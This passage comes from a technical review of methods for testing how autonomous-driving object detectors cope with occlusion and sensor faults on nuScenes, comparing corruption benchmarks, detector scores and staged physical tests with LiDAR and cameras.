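4. **Add the obstacle's own returns.** It isn't enough to move the deleted points forward to the truck's surface, because pulses that went into the open sky left no point to move. The tester therefore needs the sensor's full firing pattern, including its vertical range, which Scale AI, the company that annotated nuScenes, gives as 10° above the horizontal to 30° below it. The rear of a truck 2.5 m wide and 3.5 m high, 10 m away, would return about 650 points.

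5. **Paint the obstacle into every camera image.** Fong and colleagues give the chain of conversions, from the LiDAR to the car at the time of the scan, then to the car at the time of the image, and finally to the camera. The two times differ because the cameras take 12 images a second and the LiDAR makes 20 turns. At 30 km/h, a difference of 40 ms moves the car by 33 cm. Anything closer to the camera than the truck, like the cyclist, has to stay on top of it. Radar needs a choice, since some radar waves pass underneath vehicles. Deleting every echo behind the truck is the strictest option.

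6. **Repeat for every frame and every past sweep.** A sweep is one turn of the LiDAR, and many detectors pool several. According to the documentation of py123d, a tool for converting driving datasets, each sweep in nuScenes has its own record of the car's position. The truck can therefore stay fixed on the map while its shadow moves. nuScenes has already shifted the points in each sweep to compensate for the car's movement during the turn, and nobody can undo this. The car moves 42 cm in one turn at 30 km/h, but for the child at 14 m in the earlier example, this shifts the edge of the shadow by only about 1 cm.

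7. **Recompute each agent's visibility.** The annotation for each agent includes a visibility level and the number of LiDAR and radar points on it, as Deep Data Mining Learning's *NuScenes Dataset Tutorial* shows. All three are out of date after masking. The tester should also record what share of the rays towards the agent is still free, and add a box for the truck, or a correct detection of it will count as a false alarm.

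The annotations are only half a second apart, but at 30 km/h the car drives 4.2 m in that time. To measure how quickly a detector finds the child after the truck stops blocking the view, the tester has to interpolate the bounding boxes for the sweeps in between.

Even a perfect occlusion mask doesn't change how people behaved in the recording. If the mask simulates a truck, the human driver still chose a speed that seemed right for a street without one, and the pedestrians could still see the car coming. The result is therefore evidence only about the detector, and doesn't show how the encounter would have gone with a real truck there.

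### Designs in other toolkits

Most published tests use simpler edits. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection*, Yu, Tao and colleagues built a toolkit around faults they had seen in real driving data. To limit the LiDAR's field of view, they keep only the points within an angle $\theta_0$ on either side of straight ahead, with $\theta_0$ set to 90°, 60° or 0°. The 0° setting represents a dead LiDAR, and the other two represent production cars with one forward-facing LiDAR instead of a rotating one on the roof.

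Other researchers use the same edit to represent different things. Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, attribute the lost field of view to occlusion. Xie and colleagues keep the front 90° to represent missing LiDAR readings, and *Reliability-Driven LiDAR-Camera Fusion for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2025) mentions both occlusion and hardware limits. The edit best represents a LiDAR that has partly failed. A manufacturer that fits a forward-facing LiDAR would train its detector on forward-facing data, so testing a detector trained on full-circle data exaggerates the harm.

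Yu and colleagues illustrate object-level failure with a rainy scene in which a white car returns a normal number of points and the black car beside it almost none. They imitate this by dropping the points inside an agent's box "with a probability of 0.5". That wording could mean deleting half of each agent's points or all the points of half the agents. An agent with 16 points almost never loses all of them in the first test, but has an even chance of doing so in the second. Their 2022 preprint makes clear that they delete all of an agent's points, but the 2025 paper describes "randomized point drops" at a rate of 50% inside the boxes, which sounds like the first, milder test. *BEVFusion* (2022) uses a third version to train its detector. Half the frames stay intact, and in the others each agent has a 50% chance of losing its points, so only a quarter of agents are affected overall.

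Kong and colleagues call the similar edit described earlier "incomplete echo". It thins out the points on vehicles and bicycles but not pedestrians, so it can't test whether a system would miss a child in a dark coat.

To simulate missing cameras, Yu and colleagues drop either one camera at a time or all except the front one. Xie and colleagues use two designs that separate the effect of timing from the amount of data lost. "Camera crash" removes two, four or five of the six cameras continuously. "Frame lost" drops each camera image with probability 2/6, 4/6 or 5/6, so it removes the same number of images on average. A detector that does better under "frame lost" is probably using its memory of earlier frames. At the highest level, however, about a third of the frames have no camera images, because (5/6)⁶ is about 33%.

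Yu and colleagues also simulated lens dirt more realistically. They sprayed mud on a transparent film, held it over a real lens and photographed a white background. They then used software to cut out the mud and paste it onto the recorded images. The photographed mud has the soft edges that anything on a lens has in a camera image, which computer-drawn patches have to imitate.

LiDAR toolkits also remove whole beams. For nuScenes, Kong and colleagues list 24, 16 and 8 beams "to be dropped" at the light, moderate and heavy levels. These numbers almost certainly refer to the beams that remain, since otherwise the heavy level would be the mildest. A related edit that imitates a cheaper LiDAR supports this reading. Kong and colleagues list 24, 16 and 12 beams for it, while *MSC-Bench*, by Hao, Liu and colleagues, lists 8, 16 and 20 to drop. Each pair adds up to 32, the number of beams in the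 nuScenes LiDAR.

Beam loss is more likely than random point loss to erase a small road user completely. A child 20 m away returns about seven points, spread across two beams. If the LiDAR loses 24 of its 32 beams at random, there is a 56% chance that both of those beams are lost. If it instead loses 75% of its points at random, the chance of losing all seven is 13%. Kong and colleagues intend beam loss to represent dust and insects on the sensor, but a speck of dust blocks only a patch of the view. Removing a beam in every direction is closer to simulating a dead laser emitter.

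In a frozen-frame test, the sensor keeps sending old data that look normal, so a detector can be confident about a child who is no longer there. Yu and colleagues use nine severities based on the share of frozen frames, which are either scattered or in one block. In a 20-second scene with half its frames frozen, a single block would leave the sensor up to 10 seconds out of date, while scattered freezes usually last only a frame or two. Dong and colleagues repeat the previous frame from one kind of sensor.

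| Edit | Used by | Light | Moderate | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras missing throughout, out of 6 | Xie and colleagues, Hao and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Chance of losing each camera image | Xie and colleagues, Hao and colleagues | 2/6 | 4/6 | 5/6 |
| LiDAR beams kept, out of 32 | Kong and colleagues | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Points deleted from vehicles and bicycles | Kong and colleagues, Hao and colleagues | 75% | 85% | 95% |
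| Chance of a frozen frame | Hao and colleagues | 20% | 40% | 60% |

Most of these toolkits apply one perturbation at a time. Hao and colleagues also combine two kinds of camera loss with three kinds of LiDAR fault, which matters because a car's sensors can fail together.

### Errors that spoil a test

Leaving the annotations unchanged, as Yu and colleagues do, can give a good detector a low score. If half the agents are in front of the car and the script deletes every LiDAR point there, even a perfect LiDAR detector can't exceed 50% recall. MMDetection3D uses the point count for each box to filter out empty boxes, so outdated counts have the same effect.

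Points from old sweeps can make a detector seem better at finding hidden objects than it is. A detector that pools ten sweeps has about 70 points on a child 20 m away. If the tester masks only the latest sweep, about 63 of those points remain, so the child is still mostly visible to the detector.

Deleting a cone of LiDAR points while leaving the camera images unchanged is a fair test of a LiDAR fault, but it does not reproduce occlusion by an object such as a parked truck. A real truck would also block the camera's view of a child behind it. If the child remains visible in the images, a fusion detector can detect the child using information that the truck would have hidden.

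Coordinate conventions can also cause errors. Kumar and colleagues define left as $y < 0$ and right as $y > 0$, which reverses the sides in the usual vehicle frame, where $x$ points forward, $y$ left and $z$ up (*RS2AD-LiDAR*, 2026). nuScenes uses right-handed coordinates, so $y$ must point left if $x$ points forward and $z$ up. However, the raw LiDAR points are in the sensor's own frame, whose axes may point in other directions, so the scripts could even delete the front when the user asks for a side. The tester should convert the points to the vehicle frame first and check the result against an agent clearly visible in a side camera.

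Swapping left and right makes little difference to an average over both sides, but it matters in a test of children stepping off the kerb. In nuScenes, the nearest kerb is on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. A cone to the left also has to be centred on 90°, because $\tan^{-1}(y/x)$ measures from the $x$ axis. Reusing the forward condition would instead delete two slivers next to the $x$ axis.

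Tests with blank images can also give misleading results. Xie and colleagues simulate a missing camera by setting every pixel to zero. A covered lens produces a nearly black image, but a disconnected camera usually sends nothing, and the car's software may detect this and ignore that camera. A frozen camera keeps sending its last image. A detector that was not trained on fully black images may react to them in ways that would not occur on the road, so it makes sense to test black, absent and frozen images separately.

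The severity levels rarely reflect how often faults occur. Xie and colleagues chose theirs so that detectors would get worse without failing completely, which is useful for ranking detectors. But their camera-crash test disables an average of 3.7 of a car's six cameras, which no manufacturer would expect across its fleet. Yu and colleagues apply their faults to every frame, though they acknowledge that such faults are rare. To estimate a fleet's average performance, a tester would have to weight each level by how often it occurs in service, which requires maintenance records or fault logs.

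### A minimal protocol

Another laboratory should be able to repeat the test and get the same result. To do so, it needs at least the detector's version and confidence threshold, the list of scenes, the editing code, and one row of results per agent, listing the agent's distance, its remaining visibility, and whether the detector found it in each run.

1. **Fixed random seeds.** Draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each LiDAR point once, then delete the point if $u$ is below the dropout rate $r$. Every point missing at 50% is then also missing at 75%, so the levels differ only in severity. Use the same draws for every detector, and repeat the whole test with at least five seeds to see how much the result depends on chance. For a shadow mask, the seed should choose the obstacle and its position.

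2. **A severity ladder that starts at zero and goes high enough.** *Common Corruption Robustness of Point Cloud Detectors* (2022) counts clean data as level 0, which makes the starting point explicit. The top matters because LiDAR detection may fall sharply only under heavy occlusion, as *Evaluating the Impact of Weather Induced Sensor Occlusion* found. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) goes from 32 beams down to 16, 8, 4 and 1. For random loss, reasonable steps are 0, 25, 50, 75, 90, 95 and 99%. For a shadow mask, the tester can slide the same truck along the kerb until it hides 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the child from the LiDAR, and note how much each camera can still see.

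3. **An unperturbed control that goes through the same software.** Kumar and colleagues save their edited images as JPEG files, a format that discards some detail each time software compresses an image. Comparing them with the original files would attribute that loss to the dirt. The control images should therefore go through the same steps with the severity set to zero. If the control scores differ from those on the original files, the editing software is affecting the result.

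4. **A control mask where no agent stands.** Put the same truck at a similar distance, but where its shadow hides no annotated agent. A detector may get worse simply because the pasted truck looks odd, and this control measures that effect. Suppose the detector finds 80% of the target agents on clean data, 78% with the truck in the harmless position and 30% with the truck in front of them. Hiding the agents then accounts for 48 of the 50 points lost, and the pasted truck itself for the other two. For random point loss, the equivalent is to delete the same number of points from the road and buildings while leaving every agent's points intact.

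## Synthetic experiments: how far detection falls

*Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion* (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025) measures how a detector's score falls as one of its sensors loses data. BEVFusion turns camera images and LiDAR points into two feature maps seen from above, stacks them and searches the result for agents. The researchers ran the published networks, without retraining them, on the 6,019 validation frames of nuScenes. They either deleted a fixed share of the LiDAR points at random or blurred parts of the camera images, using outlines of real lens dirt.

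### BEVFusion with fewer and fewer points

The table gives mAP in per cent. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| LiDAR points deleted | LiDAR only | LiDAR and clean cameras | Gain from cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.68 | 68.52 | 3.84 |
| 30% | 62.58 | 67.26 | 4.68 |
| 60% | 56.94 | 63.95 | 7.01 |
| 70% | 54.65 | 62.90 | 8.25 |
| 80% | 48.06 | 59.08 | 11.02 |
| 90% | 34.09 | 50.09 | 16.00 |

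With 60% of the LiDAR points removed, the LiDAR-only version kept 88% of its clean score, and with 90% removed it kept 53%. The version that also had clean camera images kept 93% and 73%.

How much of the damage do the cameras repair at 90% loss? The recovery fraction depends on which clean score counts as full recovery:

$$\frac{50.1-34.1}{64.7-34.1} = 52\% \qquad\qquad \frac{50.1-34.1}{68.5-34.1} = 46\%$$

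The first figure compares the result with clean LiDAR alone, and the second compares it with the complete clean system. The first overstates how much the cameras recover, because they add 3.8 points even when nothing is wrong with the LiDAR. At 30% loss, its formula gives a recovery of 223%. The second figure is better for a car that normally has both sensors.

Both figures also compare two separately trained networks. The LiDAR-only scores match those of the LiDAR-only BEVFusion that Xie and colleagues tested, which never had camera input. The cameras still clearly helped, since at 90% loss the combined system scored 50.1%, compared with 34.1% for the thinned LiDAR alone and 35.6% for the cameras alone.

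Masking the cameras had much less effect on the fused system. The camera-only version fell from 35.6% to 20.9%, a loss of two fifths, while the fused version fell only from 68.5% to 65.7%. That is 1 point above the LiDAR-only score, so the masked cameras still contributed about a quarter of their usual gain. Kumar and colleagues tested only one level of camera masking, so there is no camera curve to compare with the LiDAR curve.

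They also show one object that the LiDAR-only version missed at 90% loss but the version with cameras found in the same frame. The LiDAR-only version found it five labelled frames later, when the object was closer. At two labelled frames per second, that is a delay of 2.5 s, in which a car at 30 km/h covers 21 m. This is a single example, but a delay like this would barely change mAP.

### Why the curve bends late

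The drop looks sudden partly because the horizontal axis shows the percentage of points deleted. Going from 60% to 80% deletion halves the number of remaining points, and so does going from 80% to 90%. The LiDAR-only version loses 8.9 points of mAP in the first halving and 14.0 in the second, so the curve does get steeper, but less abruptly than it appears on this axis.

The remaining steepness fits the point counts worked out earlier. Small and distant agents drop out first, and each further halving of the points affects agents closer to the car. With 90% of points deleted, a pedestrian 13 m away has about as many points as one normally has at 41 m, just beyond nuScenes' 40 m limit for scoring pedestrians.

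Merging LiDAR sweeps makes accuracy fall considerably less steeply as points are deleted. BEVFusion's standard nuScenes settings combine the latest sweep with nine earlier ones, and Kumar and colleagues don't say how they treated the earlier sweeps. Their results strongly suggest that they deleted points from those too. Deleting 90% of the latest sweep alone would have removed just 9% of the merged points, and the table shows that even a 30% loss lowers mAP by only about 2 points, but mAP fell by 31 points.

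In that case, the detector at "90% loss" had about as many points as one complete LiDAR turn provides. A pedestrian at 40 m returns about 4 points per turn, or 40 over ten turns. The chance of losing all 40 is 1.5%, compared with 66% for losing all 4 from a single turn. Nearly every agent therefore kept at least a few points, and the detector failed because they were too sparse. A parked truck would block all ten turns, so even the 34.1% at the bottom of the table isn't a worst case for occlusion.

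### Losing a beam, a direction or a whole agent

Earlier benchmarks, published between 2022 and early 2025, also removed data in more organised patterns. Most of the detectors they tested are now outdated, but the differences between the tests are still useful.

*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested five fusion detectors under both random point loss and beam loss. The random test deleted 70%, 80% or 90% of the points. The beam test left 16, 8 or 4 of the 32 beams, removing 50%, 75% or 87.5%. The beam test did more harm even though it removed less data on average (71% against 80%). BEVFusion kept 87% of its NDS under random loss and 68% under beam loss. Across the five detectors, beam loss reduced NDS by 2.5 to 2.9 times as much as random loss did. This fits the earlier calculation, in which beam loss was far more likely than random loss to erase a child at 20 m completely.

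The random-loss result also helps check the newer study. Averaging the NDS that Kumar and colleagues report at 70%, 80% and 90% loss gives a retention rate of 89%, close to the 87% that Beemelmanns and colleagues found for the same detector.

Removing LiDAR data from whole directions lowers detection further. In *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022), Yu, Tao and colleagues kept only the LiDAR points in front of the car and left all six cameras working. The fusion detector TransFusion scored 66.9% mAP on clean data, 29.3% with a 180° LiDAR view, 20.3% with a 120° view, and zero without LiDAR. It therefore kept 44% of its clean score with half of the view and 30% with a third. These are roughly the scores we would expect if the detector found almost nothing outside the LiDAR's view, even though the cameras covered the full circle.

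The missing-object test suggests the same. Yu and colleagues removed every LiDAR point from about half of the agents, chosen at random, and again left the images unchanged. CenterPoint, which uses only LiDAR and can't find an agent without points, kept 50% of its score. TransFusion, which also had clear images of the erased agents, kept 52%, so it apparently found very few of them.

Hao and colleagues ran a milder version in which vehicles and bicycles lost 75–95% of their points but usually kept some. They report minimal effects on six fusion detectors. Some of the difference arises because their edit spares pedestrians, but the contrast still supports the explanation given for the BEVFusion curve. A few scattered points are often enough for a detection, but these older systems could barely detect an agent with no points.

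Detection also falls when sensor data is out of date. When Yu and colleagues froze half of the LiDAR frames, TransFusion's score halved to 33.4%. Freezing half of the camera frames reduced it only to 65.9%.

### What newer detectors score

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) repeats several of these tests with a wider range of detectors. The table shows some of its mAP results in per cent. CMT, MEFormer and Grace-BEV (the paper's own add-on) are built or trained to cope with a missing sensor.

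| Detector | Clean | 4 beams left | LiDAR view of 120° | Half of agents without points | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint (LiDAR only) | 56.3 | 19.7 | 13.2 | 23.4 | 0.0 | – |
| TransFusion | 66.8 | 40.8 | 20.1 | 33.7 | 0.1 | 61.1 |
| BEVFusion | 66.9 | 41.2 | 20.2 | 34.3 | 0.0 | 56.2 |
| SparseFusion | 70.9 | 48.1 | 23.8 | 41.1 | 0.0 | 57.8 |
| CMT | 69.7 | 52.4 | 41.7 | 64.8 | 37.8 | 61.0 |
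| MEFormer | 70.5 | 54.3 | 49.9 | 67.1 | 41.0 | 62.1 |
| BEVFusion with Grace-BEV | 68.3 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 59.9 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

Detectors no longer have to fail completely without LiDAR. MEFormer scores 41.0% from cameras alone, and it keeps 95% of its score when half of the agents have no LiDAR points. If missing all of those agents lowers the score by about half, as CenterPoint's results suggest, MEFormer must be detecting most of them from the images. A higher clean score isn't enough to ensure this ability, since SparseFusion has the best clean score in the table and still drops to zero without LiDAR.

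These results are reassuring about a failed LiDAR or a dark coat that reflects too little laser light, but they are much weaker evidence about occlusion by a parked truck, which would block the cameras too.

Zhang and colleagues approximate occlusion somewhat more closely by removing LiDAR data from one, two or three regions that overlap annotated agents, though the cameras again keep a clear view. BEVFusion's score fell from 66.9% to 62.8% with one region removed, 57.6% with two and 50.9% with three. With Grace-BEV, it scored 66.7%, 63.9% and 59.8%.

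Newer detectors also do better in simulated weather. *SARFusion* (Zhao, Zheng and Li, 2026) describes a detector that chooses whether to rely on the cameras, the LiDAR or both for each possible agent. Its mAP fell from 71.1% on clean data to 69.2% in fog, while BEVFusion's fell from 68.5% to 54.1%. The gap was much smaller in snow, where the new detector scored 64.8% and BEVFusion 62.8%.

Simulated conditions with the same name can differ greatly in severity. BEVFusion scored 62.8% in one simulation of "snow", but in the five-level simulation that Zhang and colleagues used, its score ranged from 59.4% in the lightest snow to 0.5% in the heaviest. Both simulations edit the same nuScenes recordings. A claim that a detector "retains 92% of its performance in snow" therefore can't be interpreted without the simulation settings.

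### When a bad sensor is worse than none

Most networks learn from clean data how much to rely on each sensor, and they keep relying on it about as much after it fails. An extra sensor can therefore make detection worse, even though a detector could in principle ignore it.

A simplified example shows how this can backfire. Suppose LiDAR and camera each estimate the distance to a child, with independent errors of standard deviation $\sigma_L$ and $\sigma_C$. The system averages the estimates, giving the LiDAR a weight $w$ and the camera $1-w$. The variance of the result is

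$$\sigma^2 = w^2\sigma_L^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_C^2$$

which is worse than the LiDAR alone when

$$\frac{\sigma_C^2}{\sigma_L^2} > \frac{1+w}{1-w}$$

If the camera's errors are twice as large as the LiDAR's on clean data, the best weight is $w = 0.8$, and averaging reduces the error by about 11% compared with the LiDAR alone. With that weight fixed, the right-hand side is 9, so the car would do better without the camera once dirt makes the camera's errors more than three times as large as the LiDAR's. A system that adjusted its weights to the actual errors would avoid this problem. A real detector does far more than average two numbers, but its learned weights can also stop matching the sensors' actual errors.

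The clearest measured case involves a damaged LiDAR. Xie and colleagues gave the fused BEVFusion network clean images from six cameras but only the front 90° of the LiDAR scan, and it scored 7.9% mAP. The camera-only BEVFusion scored 35.6% on the same images. A car carrying both networks would have detected objects far better by switching to the camera-only one. Turning off the LiDAR without changing networks would not have helped, because the fused network scored zero without any LiDAR points.

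A damaged camera causes much less trouble. Xie and colleagues gave the same fused network undamaged LiDAR data and several kinds of bad image:

| Camera input | NDS |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 71.4% |
| Motion blur | 69.8% |
| Some cameras missing | 69.6% |
| All images completely black | 68.0% |
| Simulated darkness | 67.9% |
| None (separate LiDAR-only network) | 69.3% |

Detection was still slightly better with blurred images or a partial set of cameras than with no cameras. Images in simulated darkness were no more useful to the fused network than black ones, and both left it more than a point below the LiDAR-only network. So camera images harm detection only when they contain very little information, and the harm is small.

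In tests by Yu and colleagues, the camera detector DETR3D scored 14.3% mAP with dirty lenses, 25.8% with only the front camera blacked out, and 3.3% with five of the six cameras blacked out. They suggest that networks handle a black image better than a dirty one, but their results don't establish this because the tests remove very different amounts of information.

When both sensors are affected, it is harder to tell which one caused the drop in detection. In the second-heaviest snow that Zhang and colleagues simulated, the LiDAR-only CenterPoint scored 11.9%, while seven established fusion detectors scored between 6.4% and 7.6%. In the lightest snow, the fusion detectors were ahead by 4 to 5 points or more. Useless camera images may have lowered their scores in the heavier snow, but CenterPoint also has a different design and may handle false LiDAR points better. A LiDAR-only version of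 one of the fusion detectors would have made a fairer comparison.

The problem affects panoptic segmentation as well as box detection, according to Mohan (2026) in *Perception Beyond the Visible*. Panoptic segmentation assigns each part of a scene to a class and, where relevant, to an individual object. Sensor failures and calibration drift can lower the performance of leading fusion models on this task by 5–16 percentage points, and the result can be worse than with one good sensor.

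### How errors carry into forecasts

A planner needs to know where agents are now and where they will be in a few seconds. Some systems predict this with an occupancy grid, which divides the space around the car into small cubes and labels each as free or as part of a car, a pedestrian, the road and so on. In *OccStress*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues tested how errors in such grids affect forecasts up to 3 s ahead.

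The researchers corrupted the camera or LiDAR data, ran a perception network on it to produce occupancy grids, and passed the grids to five forecasting models. In a separate test, they corrupted correct grids directly. The score (mIoU) is the overlap between predicted and true cubes, averaged over classes. The table shows the nuScenes results for GenieDrive, the best of the five models.

| Source of the grids | Forecast score |
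|---|---|
| Ground truth | 42.6% |
| Cameras and LiDAR, clean | 23.4% |
| Cameras and LiDAR, damaged LiDAR data | 21.2% |
| Cameras only, clean | 17.8% |
| Cameras only, damaged images | 15.8% |

Replacing perfect grids with those from clean sensors lowers performance by 19 to 25 points, and simulating sensor damage lowers it by about 2 more. The paper's conclusion that upstream errors substantially affect the forecasts is right, but ordinary perception errors account for much more of the loss than the simulated faults.

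Damaged images reduced the camera network's own score by 28%, from 41.7% to 30.2%, and GenieDrive's forecast score by 11%. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because GenieDrive's figure averages over tests in which some of the input frames were still clean. Its smaller loss therefore doesn't show that forecasting filters out sensor faults.

Zheng and colleagues damaged one grid at a time and left the others correct. Damage to the current grid reduced the forecast score by 17–23% on average, depending on the forecaster, while damage to the oldest grid that all the models use reduced it by about 1% or less. These forecasters depend heavily on the latest grid, so correct earlier grids offer limited protection when the latest one is damaged. This is worrying in cases such as a child who was visible a second ago and is now behind a truck, although the test didn't track individual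 agents.

The direct edits were also harsher than the perception networks' real errors, which had only 17–51% as much effect in a check on one forecaster. The edits are therefore better suited to finding weaknesses than to predicting performance on the road.

### Where the benchmarks agree, and where rankings change

Three results recur across laboratories. Fusion detectors that aren't designed for missing sensors perform far worse without LiDAR than without cameras. Losing data in an organised pattern does more harm than losing a similar amount at random. A detector's score on clean data is a poor predictor of how much of that score it keeps when the data is degraded.

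Hao and colleagues found that missing cameras and thinned-out vehicles each had little effect alone but substantially reduced scores together, as would be expected if each sensor had been compensating for the other's missing data.

The rankings are less stable. Beemelmanns et al. and Hao et al. tested five of the same detectors, with identical clean scores, and calculated the average share of NDS that each detector retained.

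| Detector | Clean NDS | Retained, Beemelmanns and colleagues | Retained, Hao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMT | 72.9% | 86.5% | 67.2% |
| SparseFusion | 73.2% | 83.4% | 60.1% |
| BEVFusion | 71.4% | 83.0% | 54.9% |
| TransFusion | 70.8% | 82.4% | 60.1% |
| DeepInteraction | 69.1% | 79.5% | 59.0% |

CMT ranks first in both rankings. BEVFusion is third in one, ahead of DeepInteraction, but last in the other. The detectors are apparently the same, so the difference most likely comes from the choice of perturbations. Six of the 16 perturbations that Hao and colleagues used damage both sensors at once with separate faults.

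Studies can rank detectors differently even when they use the same perturbation. When Xie and colleagues blacked out all the cameras, BEVFusion scored 62.5% mAP and TransFusion 57.6%. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, who retrained the detectors, BEVFusion scored 56.2% and TransFusion 61.1%. Differences of a few points between published detectors may therefore reflect how they were trained more than how they combine their sensors.

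The dataset can matter even more. Yu and colleagues removed every camera except the front one from MVX-Net, an early fusion detector. On nuScenes its score fell from 61.0% to 17.5%, but on Waymo only from 59.7% to 54.3%. Kong and colleagues found that the ranking of LiDAR detectors can also change with the dataset. Measured by corruption error, where lower is better, SECOND beat the reference detector, a version of CenterPoint, on KITTI (95.9%) and nuScenes (97.5%) but did much worse on Waymo (121.4%). A manufacturer with its own sensor layout can't assume that a ranking from any of these datasets will apply to its cars.

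The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of two detectors. With the LiDAR cut to the front 90°, BEVFusion's mAP was 7.9%, more than twice TransFusion's 3.4%, but TransFusion had the higher NDS, at 34.7% to 33.4%. NDS measures box quality only on matched agents, so a detector that finds very few agents can still score over 30% if it places those few accurately. Retention rates based on NDS, including those in the table above, therefore understate the loss of agents.

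All of these detection studies report mAP, NDS or a similar average, and none gives recall for agents grouped by how much of them remains visible. The 2025 description of Occluded nuScenes is even less specific, giving one drop per model without stating the severity that caused it. Dirty cameras lower BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5% to 65.7%, but this drop doesn't show how many pedestrians the car would miss among those that only the camera detects. Dirt on the lens puts these pedestrians at particular risk, and in the recordings that Cao and colleagues analysed, with other detectors, they made up 13.7% of annotated pedestrians.

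## Staged scenes and real weather: physical tests of the same losses

Edited recordings contain only the effects that someone has programmed. Tests with real obstacles and real fog can include other effects, but testers have to stage each scene or wait for the weather, so physical tests cover far fewer scenes.

### Driving behind a parked car

The most controlled of these tests is in *MR-LiDAR*. The researchers drove a car behind a stationary vehicle on a straight campus road in China, then compared the results with those from a matching drive without the obstacle. They tested four LiDARs, with 16, 32, 80 and 128 beams, one after another on the same roadside bracket, 1.5 m above the ground. At 10 km/h, the car moved about 26 cm between scans. A drone filmed from above, so the annotators could place a box around the car even when the LiDAR received nothing from it.

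The Occlusion Ratio is the share of the car's points that the obstacle removes:

$$O = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{N_{\text{occ}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)$$

$N_{\text{occ}}$ is the number of points on the car with the obstacle in place, and $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of points at the same spot without it. To line up the two drives, the researchers shifted one along the road by up to 3 m until the counts agreed wherever the car was in plain view. A remaining alignment error of 0.3 m would change the ratio by less than 8 percentage points in 95% of frames.

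Over the partly occluded frames, the median ratio of points lost to the sensor's own clean count was 0.52 for the 16-beam LiDAR, 0.90 for the 32-beam, 0.80 for the 80-beam and 0.78 for the 128-beam. A sensor that falls from 3,000 points to 660, for example, has a higher ratio (0.78) than one that falls from 50 to 24 (0.52), but still returns far more points, so the low ratio doesn't make the 16-beam LiDAR the best choice. In the worst stretch, the 16- and 32-beam LiDARs returned about a dozen points or fewer. The 80- and 128-beam LiDARs sometimes kept tens or hundreds, but fell to single digits in places.

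The car reappeared at almost the same place for all four LiDARs, 8.86 ± 0.55 m along the road. A car at 30 km/h covers 0.55 m in 0.07 s. More beams therefore give a detector more points at the edge of the shadow but hardly affect how soon an agent comes into view. This supports the sightline geometry that shadow masks rely on, at least for this one obstacle.

### Beams that reach the target

The number of beams on a LiDAR's label is a poor guide to how many hit a road user. The researchers therefore define the effective beam count as the number of beams whose vertical angle falls between the bottom and top of the target. For evenly spaced beams, it is roughly

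$$k \approx \frac{h}{R\,\Delta_v}$$

where $h$ is the target's height, $R$ its distance and $\Delta_v$ the spacing between beams in radians. This gives the two beams mentioned earlier for a child at 20 m in nuScenes.

The 80-beam LiDAR puts 43 beams on a car at that distance. If its beams were evenly spaced over the same vertical range, it would put only 14 there. The 128-beam LiDAR puts no more beams on the car, because its 48 extra beams all point above the horizon.

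Raising the sensor from 1.5 m to 2.5 m shortened the stretch of hidden ground behind a car from 10.0 m to 4.6 m. The sightline formula also gives a shorter stretch for a higher sensor, but at 1.5 m the stretch should be much longer than 10 m, because a car of ordinary height is nearly level with the sensor. The measured stretch may be shorter because some pulses passed through the car's windows.

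The greater height also had a cost. A LiDAR can't detect the ground directly beneath it, and the radius of this blind zone is

$$r = \frac{H}{\tan\theta}$$

where $H$ is the mounting height and $\theta$ is the angle of the steepest beam below the horizon. For the 128-beam LiDAR, the radius grew from 3.24 m to 5.40 m. Points on nearby targets also fell sharply. The two larger LiDARs concentrate 50 beams in the 5° just below the horizon, and from 2.5 m up a nearby car lies mostly below that band. Their effective beam count on a car at 7.5 m dropped from 72 to 7, while the 32-beam LiDAR's only dropped from 12 to 9. A carmaker that raises a roof LiDAR to shorten shadows should therefore check how well it still covers the area next to the car.

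### Detector scores without the hardest frames

The researchers trained two detectors, CenterPoint and SECOND, separately for each LiDAR. They don't report scores for the occluded frames alone, but their results by class allow a rough estimate. With 128 beams, CenterPoint's recall within 20 m was 90.3% for cars and 100% for SUVs, e-bikes and bicycles. Size can't explain the difference, because bicycles return far fewer points than cars. Cars were the only class with occluded drives, which supplied 48% of the car frames. If the occluded frames account for all the misses and make up the same share of car frames within 20 m, CenterPoint missed about one in five occluded cars.

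The true figure for a car behind an obstacle is probably worse, for two reasons. First, the test frames almost certainly come from the same drives as the training frames, because there were only eight drives per LiDAR, each with a different combination of target, lighting and occlusion, and every class appears in the test data. Second, and more importantly, the researchers removed every frame with fewer than 40 points on the target. At an Occlusion Ratio of 0.90, a car stays in the test only if it would return at least 400 points in the open. The same cutoff would exclude an adult in full view at 13 m, given the 38 points estimated earlier for the nuScenes LiDAR.

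The drone footage showed where the car was even when it was fully hidden, so the point counts are good evidence of what an obstacle removes. But the 40-point rule excluded the fully hidden frames before scoring, so the detector scores provide little evidence of how detectors perform when the car is hardest to see.

### Two drives past a stop sign

Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested whether a detector finds a partly hidden object early enough to stop. Working at the US standards institute NIST, they drove a car towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of it. They ran five camera detectors on the images and averaged the confidence scores, counting any score below 0.20 as zero. The test required an average of at least 0.75 before the car reached its stopping distance:

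$$d = \frac{s\,t_r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250f}$$

Here $s$ is the speed in km/h, $t_r$ the reaction time in seconds and $f$ the coefficient of friction between tyres and road. The distances below are for a reaction time of 1 s and a coefficient of friction of 0.75, which is typical of dry asphalt.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Average confidence first above 0.75 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mph (16 km/h) | 5.8 m | 28 m from the sign | Fell to about 0.15 at 10 m, recovered by 7 m |
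| 25 mph (40 km/h) | 19.8 m | 13 m from the sign | Stayed high |

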